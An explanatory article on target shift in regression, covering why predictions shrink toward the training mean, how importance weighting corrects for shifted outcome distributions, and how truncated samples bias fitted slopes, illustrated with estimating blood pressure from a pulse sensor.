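# Target-range shift in regression: why predictions regress toward the training mean, and how reweighting the training data can counter it

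## Regression, conditional means and the ways data can shift

In statistics and machine learning, regression means predicting a number from other data, such as a house price from floor area and location, or a patient's blood pressure from a finger sensor. The number is the outcome, written y, and the data used to predict it are the input, written x. A regression model is a rule f that turns each x into a prediction f(x). Researchers fit the rule to training examples, for which they know both x and y, and then use it to predict y in cases where it has not been measured.

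The people on whom a model is used often differ from the training cases. A model fitted mostly to people with middling outcomes tends to predict too low for people at the top of the range and too high for people at the bottom. This problem is worst under target-range shift, where the outcomes among the people on whom the model is used cover a wider range than the training outcomes, or a displaced one.

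### Squared error and the conditional mean

Fitting a rule requires a measure of how wrong a prediction is. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (Kimura and Hino, 2024) describes the standard setup, in which the training examples are independent draws from a distribution p(x, y). This distribution gives the probability (or, for continuous quantities, the density) of each combination of input and outcome. The goal is to find the rule with the smallest expected error on the cases it will meet. That expectation can't be computed because p is unknown, so the fitting procedure minimises the average error over the training examples instead. This average is an unbiased estimate of the expected error, provided that the training examples and the later cases come from the same distribution.

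The usual measure is the squared error, (y − f(x))². To see where it leads, fix one input x and consider all the cases that share it. They need not share an outcome: two patients with identical pulse recordings can have different blood pressures. Let m be the average outcome among these cases, which statisticians call the conditional mean and write E[y | x], and let a be any number the model might predict for them. Because y − a = (y − m) + (m − a), the expected squared error splits into

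E[(y − a)² | x] = E[(y − m)² | x] + 2(m − a) · E[y − m | x] + (m − a)².

The middle term is zero because deviations from an average cancel out. The first term measures the spread of outcomes among people with the same x, and it does not contain a, so the prediction cannot affect it. The last term is smallest, at zero, when a = m. Since this holds for every x, a model flexible enough to give each input its own prediction minimises squared error by predicting the conditional mean everywhere. A less flexible model, such as a straight line, gets as close to the conditional mean as its shape allows.

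Other measures of error lead to other predictions. Suppose five patients have the same pulse recording but different values of systolic blood pressure (SBP), the peak pressure in the arteries as the heart contracts. Their mean SBP is 130 millimetres of mercury (mmHg) and their median, the middle value, is 120 mmHg.

| Patient | True SBP | Squared error if the model predicts 130 | Squared error if it predicts 120 | Absolute error if it predicts 130 | Absolute error if it predicts 120 |
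|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 112 | 324 | 64 | 18 | 8 |
| B | 116 | 196 | 16 | 14 | 4 |
| C | 120 | 100 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| D | 132 | 4 | 144 | 2 | 12 |
| E | 170 | 1,600 | 2,500 | 40 | 50 |
| Average | 130 | 444.8 | 544.8 | 16.8 | 14.8 |

The mean minimizes squared error, and the median minimizes absolute error, the plain distance between prediction and truth. Raising the prediction from 120 by 1 mmHg adds 1 to the absolute errors of A, B and C and subtracts 1 from those of D and E, so the total rises. Lowering it also raises the total, because the errors of C, D and E grow and only those of A and B shrink. The prediction that minimizes absolute error thus depends on how many patients lie on each side of it, and hardly on how far away they are. If E's pressure were 200 instead of 170, the mean would rise to 136 and the median would stay at 120.

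Switching from squared to absolute error can reverse a ranking. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, simulated 100,000 daily forecasts of a volatile asset price. One forecaster knew the process that generated the prices and always gave the true conditional mean; another answered 0.05 every day. The first forecaster won on squared error, 5.07 to 7.61, but the second won on absolute error, 0.96 to 0.97, because the prices had a long upper tail and their median was less than half their mean. A forecaster who gave the conditional median had an absolute error of 0.86. Gneiting advises choosing the measure before anyone makes a prediction. That applies to blood-pressure research, where papers often report mean absolute error (MAE) whatever their models minimised in training. When outcomes are distributed symmetrically around their centre, the mean and median coincide, and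 the choice of measure matters much less.

The conditional mean in this derivation is an average over a particular population, so it can change when the population does. Liu and Guo (2026) state formally in *Learning under Target Shift* that the best rule for a new population is the conditional mean in that population, while ordinary training minimises the error in the old one. Whether the old and new conditional means agree depends on what has changed between the populations.

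### Three ways for the data to change

Any joint distribution factors in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x) = p(y) · p(x | y).

In the first version, we draw an input and then an outcome from among the people who have that input. In the second, we draw an outcome and then an input from among the people who have that outcome. The two are interchangeable as descriptions of a single population, but not when the population changes, because a change may leave one factor of one version intact while altering both factors of the other.

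Covariate shift is a change in p(x), the distribution of the inputs (or "covariates"), that leaves p(y | x) unchanged. Suppose a model predicts a patient's later loss of kidney function from age, diet and smoking, and a health service moves it from a university town to a retirement town. The inputs change a great deal, but a 70-year-old smoker may face much the same loss in either place. The conditional mean is then the same function of x as before, so a model that had learned it perfectly would need no correction. Real models learn it imperfectly. Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012) point out in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* that fitting from limited data favours simple rules that work where the training inputs were common, and such a rule may do badly for the 70-year-olds.

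In target shift, by contrast, p(y) changes and p(x | y) stays the same. *ReTaSA* (Kim, Zhang et al., 2024), a paper on target shift in regression, gives the example of the SOFA score, which grades how badly a patient's organs are failing. Large hospitals receive sicker patients, so high scores are common there and rare in small clinics. Patients with the same score are assumed to look alike in both places, but a model trained in the large hospital may still do poorly in the clinic.

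A change in p(y) alters p(y | x) even if p(x | y) stays the same, because by Bayes' rule p(y | x) is proportional to p(x | y) · p(y). Suppose 80% of people with a disease have a certain symptom, as do 10% of people without it. In a hospital where 50 of 100 patients have the disease, 40 of them have the symptom, along with 5 of the others. A patient with the symptom therefore has the disease in 40 cases out of 45, or 89%. In a clinic where 10 of 100 patients have the disease, 8 of them have the symptom, along with 9 of the others, so the figure is 8 out of 17, or 47%. If y is 1 for disease and 0 for health, these percentages are the conditional means of y given the symptom. A model fitted to the hospital's data would be right for hospital patients with the symptom, but its predictions would be far too high for those in the clinic.

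The third kind, often called concept shift, is a change in the relation between input and outcome, so that neither p(y | x) nor p(x | y) stays the same. The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives the example of diagnostic criteria for mental illness, which change over time, so that the same complaints lead to a different diagnosis. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, describe a version in which health centres in one project grade the same scans by slightly different rules. Target shift also changes p(y | x), as the symptom example showed, but there the new p(y) is enough to work out the new p(y | x). Under concept shift it is not. Castro and colleagues see no clear remedy without further assumptions, and expect that it may be necessary to recalibrate the labels or redo some of them.

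Published papers sometimes use these names differently. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) lists a change of scanner among the common causes of covariate shift. Castro and colleagues classify it separately, as "acquisition shift", because a new scanner gives a different image of the same body. The distinction matters here because a new sensor changes p(x | y), which breaks the target-shift assumption.

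The word "target" has two meanings in this literature. In regression it usually means the outcome, the number the model predicts. In research on domain adaptation, which studies how to move a model from one setting to another, the "target domain" is the new setting and the "source domain" is the one that supplied the training examples. *Causally-Aware Information Bottleneck for Domain Adaptation* (2026) uses both senses in describing cases where "the target variable is missing in the target domain". Calling the number the "outcome" and the people on whom the model will be used the "deployment population" avoids this confusion. The established term "target shift", also called "label shift", uses the first sense and means a shift in the outcome.

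### Which way the cause runs

Data from one population cannot show which factor will stay the same in the next. Schölkopf and colleagues base a guess on the principle that the mechanism turning a cause into its effect does not depend on how common each cause is. If the input causes the outcome, as diet affects the kidneys, the mechanism is p(y | x), and covariate shift is more plausible in a new population. If the outcome causes the input, as a disease causes symptoms, the mechanism is p(x | y), and a change in how common the disease is brings target shift. According to *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings* (2022), many risk-prediction tasks are of the first kind and many diagnostic tasks are of the second.

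Castro and colleagues suggest testing whether a medical image causes its label by asking if the label would have changed had someone digitally edited the image beforehand. A radiologist's outline of a tumour would have changed, so the image causes that label, but a laboratory result from a biopsy would not.

Selection can also produce target shift, whether x causes y or y causes x. If a case's chance of entering the dataset depends only on its outcome, then p(x | y) is the same in the dataset as in the population, and only p(y) differs. Castro and colleagues give hospital admission and the deliberate balancing of a training set as examples of this kind of selection.

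Shifts in real data seldom affect only one factor of the distribution. The textbook chapter describes a startup developing a blood test for a disease of older men. Healthy older men were hard to recruit, so the company used blood from university students as its healthy comparison group. The two groups were easy to tell apart, but they differed in age, hormones, diet and much else unrelated to the disease. The chapter calls this an extreme covariate shift that conventional methods probably could not correct. One could also call it a failure of the target-shift assumption, since the blood of healthy people in the training set did not resemble the blood of healthy people in the clinic. Reweighting the students' samples would not have supplied data from healthy older men.

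### The running case: blood pressure from a pulse signal

Photoplethysmography (PPG) is the technique behind the green or red light on the back of many smartwatches and in hospital finger clips. A lamp shines into the skin, and a detector measures how much light passes through or bounces back. Each heartbeat pushes extra blood into the tissue, and the blood absorbs some of the light, so the detector records a wave for every pulse. The signal tracks blood volume rather than pressure, but researchers try to estimate both SBP and diastolic pressure (DBP), the low point between beats, from it. According to *Continuous Cuffless Blood Pressure Estimation Using PPG* (Potail, Manjunatha and colleagues, 2026), this is reasonable because arteries stiffen as the pressure inside them rises, so the pulse wave travels faster and reaches the finger sooner, and because the shape of the wave carries some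 further information.

By the editing test, blood pressure causes the pulse signal, since altering a stored pulse recording would not change the cuff reading. Target shift is therefore the natural starting assumption, though an imperfect one. Potail and colleagues list age, arterial stiffness, medication, temperature and sensor fit among the factors that alter the wave at the same pressure. The large public datasets also come from intensive care units and operating rooms, where patients are often sedated, so a patient's pulse in these datasets may differ from a commuter's even when both have an SBP of 150.

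Potail and colleagues note that those datasets also contain far more normal pressures than high or low ones, so a model can achieve a low average error while failing in the ranges where doctors decide on treatment. Underestimating a high pressure may delay that treatment, and close to half of the 1.4 billion adults whom the World Health Organization counted as having hypertension in 2024 did not know they had it. Some error at the ends of the range would remain even if training and deployment patients matched exactly, because, as *Outcome-Calibrated Regression and Predicted Outcome-Based Inference* (Lee and Chen, 2026) shows, least-squares predictions that are right on average for each input are still wrong on average for each true outcome. The mismatch between the two groups of patients adds to this error. If a developer weights each training patient by how common that patient's pressure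 is in the deployment population, how much does the error at the ends fall, and how much does it rise for everyone else?

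## Why accurate predictors shrink toward the mean without any shift

Even if the training patients match the deployment population exactly and the model predicts the conditional mean for everyone, some error remains at both ends of the range. Its size depends on how well the input predicts the outcome.

### Predictions vary less than outcomes

The variance of a quantity is its average squared distance from its mean, and the standard deviation (SD) is the square root of the variance. Write m for the model's prediction, here the conditional mean, and μ for the mean outcome in the whole population. Each outcome y is the sum of the prediction m and a leftover, y − m. Among people with the same input the leftover averages zero, whatever m happens to be, so the prediction and the leftover are uncorrelated and their variances add up:

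Var(y) = Var(m) + Var(y − m).

R², a common measure of accuracy, is the share of the outcome's variance that the predictions account for, or 1 − Var(y − m)/Var(y). By the equation above, this equals Var(m)/Var(y), so the predictions vary less than the outcomes unless R² is 1. At an R² of 0.64, for example, the predictions' SD is √0.64 = 0.8 times the outcomes' SD.

The same split gives the average prediction for people who share a true outcome. Covariance measures how far two quantities move together. Since m is uncorrelated with the leftover, its covariance with y is just Var(m). If we plot predictions against true outcomes and fit a straight line, the slope is this covariance divided by Var(y), which is R² again. The average prediction for people with true outcome y is therefore

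E[m | y] = μ + R²(y − μ).

The shrinkage factor of the conditional mean is R². Lee and Chen derive the same slope for ordinary least squares, which fits a linear rule by minimising squared error. The formula is exact when inputs and outcomes jointly follow a normal distribution. With other distributions, the average prediction may follow a curve, and R² is then the slope of the best-fitting straight line.

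### Two ways to be unbiased

When we instead plot true outcomes against predictions, the slope is the covariance divided by Var(m), which is exactly 1. If the model predicts 145 for a group of patients, their true pressures average 145. But among people with the same true outcome y, Lee and Chen give the average error as (R² − 1)(y − μ), which is negative above the mean and positive below it.

An accurate predictor can look unbiased when its errors are sorted by prediction and biased when the same errors are sorted by outcome. Tichy (2023), in *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma*, calls the first sorting "forward-looking" and the second "backward-looking". His example is a supermarket that forecasts daily sales for about 10,000 items. For every item that sold nothing on a given day, the forecast was too high, because sales can't be negative and any item that might sell has expected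 sales above zero. Even a perfect forecaster could not have avoided this. Yet the items forecast to sell two units may well have sold two on average.

### One reading per patient

Let the true SBP in a population follow a normal distribution with mean 120 mmHg and SD 15. A sensor gives one reading per patient, equal to the true SBP plus a random error that averages zero and also has an SD of 15. (A real pulse sensor records a wave, but a single number keeps the arithmetic simple.) The readings have a variance of 15² + 15² = 450, and true differences between patients supply 225 of it, or half. A squared-error fit to many such patients gives the rule

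prediction = 120 + 0.5 × (reading − 120).

A reading of 170 thus leads to a prediction of 145. Patients at 170 are much rarer in this population than patients at 145, so a reading of 170 is about 16 times as likely to come from a patient at 145 with an error of 25 as from a patient at 170 with no error.

Patients whose true SBP is 170 mmHg have readings that average 170, but the shrinkage factor of 0.5 brings their average prediction down to 145, which is 25 too low. Over the whole population, though, the rule is more accurate than the raw reading, with a root mean squared error (RMSE) of 10.6 mmHg against 15.

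| True SBP | Average prediction | RMSE of the prediction | RMSE of the raw reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 100 | 21.4 | 15 |
| 100 | 110 | 12.5 | 15 |
| 120 | 120 | 7.5 | 15 |
| 140 | 130 | 12.5 | 15 |
| 170 | 145 | 26.1 | 15 |

The prediction has the smaller RMSE for patients whose true value is between about 94 and 146, who make up 92% of the population. The raw reading has the smaller RMSE for the other 8%, including the patients a doctor would most want to find.

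The shrinkage factor depends on the sensor's error. As the error approaches zero, the factor approaches 1 and the prediction approaches the reading. As the error grows without bound, the factor approaches 0, the prediction approaches 120 for everyone, and the RMSE approaches 15, the SD of the outcome.

### Noisy inputs and neural networks

Astronomers run into the same effect when they estimate a star's properties from a noisy spectrum. Ting (2024), in *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values*, derives its size for an outcome that is a fixed multiple, β, of some true input. The model receives the true input plus a random error. The error widens the spread of the observed inputs but leaves their covariance with the outcome unchanged. Since the fitted slope is that covariance divided by the variance of the observed inputs, it comes out too shallow, at β multiplied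 by

1 / (1 + (error SD / signal SD)²).

Statisticians call this effect attenuation bias or regression dilution. The signal SD is the spread of the error-free inputs. In the blood-pressure example, the signal SD and error SD are both 15, so the formula gives 0.5. If the signal SD is ten times the error SD, it gives 0.99.

Using a more flexible model does not prevent this shrinkage. In *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values II*, Ting (2025) tested a neural network with two hidden layers of 64 units each and more than 4,000 adjustable parameters. The true inputs were spread evenly between −5 and 5, the outcome was twice the true input, and the network trained on 1,000 examples with random error added to the inputs. Ting then measured the slope of its predictions against the truth on 200 new examples. The slope was about 0.1 at a signal-to-noise ratio (signal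 SD divided by error SD) of 0.3, about 0.5 at a ratio of 1, and about 0.9 at a ratio of 3. Ordinary linear regression followed the same curve. The R² result leads us to expect this, since a more flexible model cannot recover information that the input does not contain.

Weight decay, a penalty on large network weights, did not change the factor either, at any of the strengths Ting tried. This penalty restrains a model's predictions, so it would be unlikely to help when they already vary too little.

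Ting also argues that more training data cannot help. In the 2024 paper's direct test, which used linear regression with five inputs, the factor moved closer to the formula's value, not to 1, as the training set grew. More patients allow a more exact estimate of the conditional mean, but the conditional mean itself shrinks.

More information about each patient does reduce the shrinkage. In Ting's simulated stellar spectra at a signal-to-noise ratio of 10 (defined here by the total light, so the data are noisy), the factor for a star's iron content was 0.63 with ten wavelengths and 0.85 with a hundred. All the wavelengths respond to the same property of the star, so their separate errors partly cancel. Averaging four blood-pressure readings with independent errors likewise cuts the error SD from 15 to 7.5, which raises the factor to 0.8 and the average prediction for patients at 170 from 145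 to 160.

Even when the input is measured without error, R² can be below 1 and predictions can shrink toward the mean. Suppose a sensor timed the pulse wave perfectly, but two patients with the same timing had different blood pressures because one had stiffer arteries. Predictions from the timing would still shrink. *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) gives a simpler example, in which the outcome is random and the only possible values are 0, ½ and 1. Training with squared error moves the forecast to the mean, ½, even in a variant where training with cross-entropy, which fits a probability to each value, gives ½ zero probability.

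This qualifies Ting's conclusion that scatter in the outcome causes no bias. Ting measures shrinkage against the outcome without that scatter. This comparison is right when the scatter comes from errors in the recorded training outcomes, such as blood-pressure cuff errors, because the model isn't meant to predict them. But real differences between patients with the same input are part of the outcome the model is meant to predict, so the comparison is wrong for them.

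### Balanced data and perfect labels

According to Ting, astronomers have often blamed this bias on inaccurate labels or on too few training examples at the extremes. To test these explanations, the 2024 paper used true inputs spread evenly over their range and labels with no error. The factor was still below 1, at 0.99 when the signal SD was ten times the error SD and 0.5 when the two were equal. Shrinkage can therefore occur without bad labels or a shortage of extreme cases, and a developer who collects equal numbers of patients at every pressure should still expect some shrinkage.

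Ting goes further, calling these explanations incorrect and the factors usually blamed irrelevant. That claim is too strong when applied to the balance of the training data. The simulation contained no imbalance, so it cannot show what imbalance would add. The formula also contains the signal SD, which depends on which cases are in the training set. If the signal SD doubles while the error SD stays the same, a factor of 0.5 becomes 0.8. Ting is right that the bias persists whatever the distribution, but its size depends on how widely the training outcomes are spread.

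Balance also changes where the error falls. When outcomes are evenly spread and the sensor's error is small compared with their range, a reading in the middle is as likely to be too high as too low, and the conditional mean is close to the reading. Shrinkage is strongest near the two ends, because a reading at the edge of the range can only have come from patients whose true outcomes are at the edge or further in. Ting's formula uses a single factor, which averages over this variation.

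### Galton's regression and badly fitted models

The word "regression" comes from a related effect. In *Regression towards Mediocrity in Hereditary Stature* (1886), Francis Galton compared the heights of 930 adult children with the average height of their two parents, after multiplying the women's heights by 1.08 to put both sexes on one scale. When parents were 3 inches taller than average, their children were only about 2 inches taller than average. The same table also showed the effect in the other direction, since people 3 inches taller than average had parents who were only about 1 inch taller than average.

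Any two imperfectly correlated quantities regress toward the mean, whichever one we sort by, even without a model. Galton compared inheritance to pouring water into wine, with a line of ordinary ancestors diluting whatever was exceptional in the parents. Dilution cannot be the whole explanation, because the parents of exceptional children also tend to be closer to the mean than their children, and parents inherit nothing from their children.

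Regression toward the mean also happens between repeated measurements when we choose people by a noisy reading, which is Galton's effect. In the blood-pressure example, patients who read 170 this week will average 145 next week, even if nobody's true pressure has changed. A clinic that treated them in between might credit the treatment for the drop. Predictive shrinkage appears when we choose patients by their true pressure instead. Patients whose true pressure is 170 have readings that average 170 every week, but if the model makes a new prediction from each week's reading alone, its predictions for them average 145.

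Poor fitting can also compress predictions. Unlike the shrinkage of the conditional mean, this is a fault that developers can fix. One cause is over-regularisation, which is too strong a penalty on large coefficients. Suppose such a penalty reduced the slope in the example from 0.5 to 0.25. The table compares the resulting rule with three others that use the same sensor.

| Rule | Overall RMSE | Average prediction for patients at 170 | Average true SBP of patients predicted 130 |
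|---|---|---|---|
| Raw reading | 15 | 170 | 125 |
| Conditional mean (slope 0.5) | 10.6 | 145 | 130 |
| Over-regularised rule (slope 0.25) | 11.9 | 132.5 | 140 |
| 120 for everyone | 15 | 120 | nobody has this prediction |

The last column distinguishes good shrinkage from bad, which the third column cannot do because both the conditional mean and the over-regularised rule fall short of 170. Patients for whom the over-regularised rule predicts 130 have a true average of 140, so the penalty is too strong. Tichy recommends this check of grouping cases by prediction and comparing each group's average outcome with the number predicted.

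The check can miss underfitting, which occurs when a model is too simple for the pattern in the data. The rule that predicts 120 for everyone passes because the whole population does average 120. Tichy notes that giving every grocery item the same average forecast would also look unbiased overall. Grouping patients by input reveals the problem, because those with a reading of 160 average 140, not 120. A better model can fix underfitting with the same data, but no rule that uses only this one reading can have an RMSE below 10.6.

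### Is the shrinkage a defect?

A device that puts patients with a true SBP of 170 at 145, on average, is not necessarily broken, because judging devices only by patients who turn out to have high pressure can favor a worse one. In *Forecaster's Dilemma*, Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) simulated 10,000 outcomes with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, two-thirds of it unpredictable. One forecaster knew everything that could be known in advance, and another added 2.5 to each of the first one's forecasts. Their mean squared errors were 0.67 and 6.96. When only the outcomes above 1.64, the top 5%, were scored, the order reversed, with 2.12 for the first forecaster and 1.61 for the second. The first forecaster's R² was one third, so when the outcome was 3, the forecasts averaged only 1.

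Similarly, adding 25 to every prediction would make the blood-pressure device right on average for patients at 170, but it would then predict 145 for the average patient.

Shrinkage by itself also does not hide high-risk patients, because the rule in the example leaves patients in the same order as their readings. A clinic that followed up every reading above 140 can select exactly the same people by following up every prediction above 130. The harm comes from applying the old cut-off to the predictions. Of patients with a true SBP of 150, about 75% have a reading above 140, but only 25% have a prediction above 140. The best cut-off depends on how harmful a missed case is compared with a false alarm, and stretching the predictions does not settle that.

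The objection is much stronger when researchers use predictions in place of measured outcomes. If a drug lowers everyone's true SBP by 10 mmHg, the readings fall by 10 but the predictions fall by only 5, so a trial that relied on the predictions would find half the real effect. Lee and Chen prove more generally that an association estimated from least-squares predictions is R² times its true size, provided that the other variable is related to the predictions only through the true outcome. A good fit reduces this bias but doesn't remove it. According to *Debiasing Machine Learning Predictions for Causal Inference Without Additional Ground Truth Data* (2025), which studies poverty estimates from satellite images, models that predict new cases accurately can still understate treatment effects.

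Shrinkage also distorts individual predictions. Ting describes a star whose metal content is −2 on astronomers' logarithmic scale. If the training stars centre on −1 and the shrinkage factor is 0.5, the model would predict about −1.5, and an astronomer might assign the star to the wrong part of the Milky Way. *Is machine learning good or bad for the natural sciences?* (2024) argues more broadly that labels from flexible regressions carry uncontrolled biases into any later analysis that combines them.

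For these uses, a slope of 1 may be worth a larger error. In the example, the raw reading has a slope of 1 and an RMSE of 15, compared with 10.6 for the conditional mean. Lee and Chen's outcome-calibrated regression and Ting's LatentNN are both designed to give a slope of 1 by changing how the model is fitted. The shrunken prediction is better for someone who wants the best single guess about the next patient from the same population.

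## What a narrow range of training outcomes adds

The shrunken prediction is the best single guess only if the next patient comes from the same population as the training data. Suppose the sensor from the running example moves to a hypertension clinic, where pressures are higher and vary more. A patient with a given true pressure still produces the same spread of readings, so this is a target shift. But the mean true pressure for a given reading changes, and the model still predicts the old mean.

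### Reweighting the conditional distribution

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. Write p_train and p_dep for the densities in the training and deployment populations. Under target shift p(x | y) is the same in both, so

p_dep(y | x) = p(x | y) · p_dep(y) / p_dep(x),

p_train(y | x) = p(x | y) · p_train(y) / p_train(x).

Dividing one equation by the other removes p(x | y) and leaves

p_dep(y | x) = w(y) · p_train(y | x) · p_train(x) / p_dep(x), where w(y) = p_dep(y) / p_train(y).

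Statisticians call w(y) the importance weight. It is 2 for an outcome twice as common in deployment as in training, and ½ for one half as common. The ratio p_train(x) / p_dep(x) does not contain y, so for a given input it only scales the distribution to add up to 1. Hence

p_dep(y | x) ∝ w(y) · p_train(y | x).

The same rule applies to the earlier example of a disease and its symptom. Half the hospital's patients had the disease, compared with a tenth of the clinic's, so each diseased patient gets a weight of 0.2 and each healthy patient a weight of 1.8. These weights turn the hospital's 40 diseased and 5 healthy patients with the symptom into 8 and 9, so 8 in 17 have the disease, which matches the clinic's figure.

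The scaling constant needs no separate information. Kim and colleagues and Liu and Guo both derive that p_dep(x) / p_train(x) equals the average of w(y) among training cases with input x. The conditional mean in deployment is therefore a weighted average over training cases:

E_dep[y | x] = E_train[w(y) · y | x] / E_train[w(y) | x].

Subtracting the training mean from both sides shows how far off a model is if it has learned the training version perfectly:

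E_dep[y | x] − E_train[y | x] = Cov_train(w(y), y | x) / E_train[w(y) | x].

The model is right for a given input if the weight and the outcome are uncorrelated among the training patients who share that input. If higher outcomes tend to carry higher weights, it predicts too low. The formula does not depend on the number of training cases, so more data from the same source will not remove the error. *Importance Weighting Correction of Regularized Least-Squares for Target Shift* (Gogolashvili, 2026) proves this for kernel ridge regression, a flexible method that predicts from similarity to training cases. With wrong weights, including the weight of 1 that ordinary training gives every case, the fit converges to a regression function that generally differs from the one for the deployment population.

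### The running example in the clinic

Let true SBP in the clinic follow a normal distribution with mean 140 mmHg and SD 20, while the sensor's error keeps its SD of 15. The readings now have a variance of 400 + 225 = 625, of which true differences supply 400. The shrinkage factor of the best predictor is therefore 0.64, and its rule is

prediction = 140 + 0.64 × (reading − 140).

The trained model still uses 120 + 0.5 × (reading − 120), so it predicts 145 for a reading of 170. In the training population, that reading was about 16 times as likely to come from a patient whose true value was 145 as from one whose true value was 170. The importance weight is 2.9 at 145 and 63 at 170, which multiplies the odds in favour of 170 by about 22. In the clinic, a true value of 170 is therefore 1.3 times as likely as 145, and the best prediction for this reading is 159.

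| True SBP | Average prediction, trained model | Average prediction, best predictor | RMSE, trained model | RMSE, best predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 110 | 114.4 | 12.5 | 17.3 |
| 120 | 120 | 127.2 | 7.5 | 12.0 |
| 140 | 130 | 140 | 12.5 | 9.6 |
| 170 | 145 | 159.2 | 26.1 | 14.4 |
| Whole clinic | 130 | 140 | 16.0 | 12.0 |

Over the whole clinic, the raw reading has an RMSE of 15.0, so the trained model is now worse than no model. Its developer would not have seen this in a test on held-out patients from the training population, where the same model has an RMSE of 10.6 and easily beats the raw reading.

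Some shrinkage remains even in the best predictor. For patients at 170, its predictions average 10.8 too low, and no rule that uses only this one reading can have an overall RMSE below 12.0. The trained model's predictions at that pressure are 25 too low. The change of population accounts for 14.2 of that error, and the sensor's noise accounts for the rest.

The trained model shrinks predictions toward 120 instead of 140, and it shrinks them too strongly, multiplying deviations by 0.5 instead of 0.64. Its mean squared error in the clinic is 256, of which irreducible noise accounts for 144, the wrong centre for 100 and the wrong slope for only 12. If the clinic had kept the mean of 120 and differed only in its SD of 20, the trained model's RMSE would have been 12.5, against a best possible 12.0. A range that is too narrow but correctly centred therefore adds little to the average error over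 all patients. It matters more for patients at 170, for whom the trained model's predictions would average 145 and the best possible predictions 152.

Correcting for the shift also increases the error for some patients. The trained model has a smaller error than the best predictor for patients whose true SBP is between about 64 and 133, who make up 36% of the clinic. These patients are near the centre of the training population, so pulling predictions toward 120 reduces their error. But the best predictor almost halves the error for patients at 170.

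### How the harm depends on the signal

The covariance formula implies that a narrow range of training outcomes doesn't distort the model's predictions when the input determines the outcome exactly. The weight then multiplies a distribution concentrated on a single value, and scaling the total probability back to 1 restores the original distribution. Varying the sensor's error in the example shows how quickly the distortion grows as that error increases.

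| Sensor error SD | Shrinkage factor, trained model | Shrinkage factor, best predictor | Average predictions at 170 (trained, best) | Clinic RMSE (trained, best) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 170, 170 | 0, 0 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 165, 168 | 5.3, 4.9 |
| 15 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 145, 159 | 16.0, 12.0 |
| 30 | 0.20 | 0.31 | 130, 149 | 23.4, 16.6 |
| No usable signal | 0 | 0 | 120, 140 | 28.3, 20.0 |

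When the signal is weak, the model's predictions depend mostly on the outcomes in its training population, so a change of population does the most damage. The same shift in patients can therefore be harmless for one blood pressure sensor and cause large errors for another. Two developers may disagree about whether distribution shift matters simply because one has the better signal.

A perfect signal prevents regression toward the mean only within the range of outcomes in the training data. If a sensor times the pulse wave without error but every training patient had an SBP below 140, the data contain no pulse wave from a patient at 170. The model's prediction for such a patient depends on how it extrapolates.

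### Selecting on inputs and selecting on outcomes

Whether a narrow range of training outcomes makes predictions too flat depends on how the range became narrow. Suppose a team trains a new model on patients from the clinic itself, but keeps either only those whose readings are below 140 or only those whose true SBP is below 140. In both cases it fits a straight line by least squares.

| Training patients | Mean true SBP | SD of true SBP | Slope of fitted line | Prediction for a reading of 170 |
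|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone in the clinic | 140 | 20 | 0.64 | 159 |
| Readings below 140 | 127 | 15.4 | 0.64 | 159 |
| True SBP below 140 | 124 | 12.1 | 0.39 | 142 |

Selecting patients by their readings narrows the range of outcomes considerably but doesn't change the regression line. For each reading, the team kept either all the patients or none, so the average outcome among those it kept is still correct. This is covariate shift, in which p(y | x) stays the same. The line is also correct for readings outside the training data, but only because the true relation is linear.

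Selecting patients by true SBP changes the relationship between the sensor reading and average true pressure. Dropping patients whose true pressure is above 140 removes some of those with a reading of 130, a larger share at 140, and a still larger share at 150. The higher the reading, the more likely a remaining patient's sensor read too high, so the fitted line flattens. At high readings, a flexible model does worse than the line. If it learned the mean true pressure of the retained patients at each reading exactly, it would predict 135 for a reading of 170, because none of them has a true pressure above 140.

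The difference is easy to miss in practice because researchers may describe both kinds of selection as data cleaning. Discarding blurred pulse recordings selects on the input, while discarding patients whose cuff pressure looks implausibly high selects on the outcome. The protection for selection on inputs also holds only if the model receives the input in question. For example, selecting on age when the model isn't given age can change the average pressure among patients with the same pulse wave.

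An income-support experiment in New Jersey and Pennsylvania in the late 1960s excluded families who had earned more than one and a half times the poverty line in the preceding year. Hausman and Wise (1976), in *The Evaluation of Results from Truncated Samples*, explain how this biases estimates of the effect of education on earnings. At low levels of education, most people earn less than the limit and stay in the sample. At high levels, only those who earn unusually little for their education remain, so a line fitted to the remaining points is too flat. The least-squares estimates for the year before the experiment were "strongly biased toward zero" compared with estimates that accounted for the exclusion.

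The bias was likely to continue after the selection year. Although the limit applied only to the year before the experiment, Hausman and Wise, using data on 276 men, estimated that about 86% of the variation in earnings left unexplained by education, age and similar factors was permanent. Someone who earned little for his education in one year usually did so in the next. The same problem arises at later visits in a blood-pressure study that admits people on the basis of one cuff measurement, to the extent that their pressures stay the same.

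They corrected for this by modeling the exclusion. They assumed that the logarithm of earnings follows a straight line in the inputs, with normally distributed deviations. For each person, they divided the usual probability density by the probability that someone with those characteristics would fall below the limit, then chose the coefficients that made the observed data most likely. They gave a fuller treatment the next year in Wise and Hausman (1977), *Social Experimentation, Truncated Distributions, and Efficient Estimation*. According to *Computationally and Statistically Efficient Truncated Regression* (2020), they established that this estimator converges on the right coefficients as the sample grows.

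The method recovers the slope for people above the limit without observing any of them, which no weighting of the retained cases could do. It does so by assuming a straight line and normal deviations, and if that assumption is wrong, the answer may be too. Kouridakis, Kalavasis and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Regression with Unknown Truncation Beyond Gaussian Features*, study the harder problem in which the analyst does not know which outcomes the data omit, as with star surveys that pass through several layers of instruments and filters. This problem cannot be solved without some assumption about the omitted set. Their algorithm estimates the coefficients efficiently if the retained outcomes form a limited number of intervals and at least a constant fraction of cases are retained, but it too assumes a linear relation with normal noise.

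### Rare outcomes and absent ones

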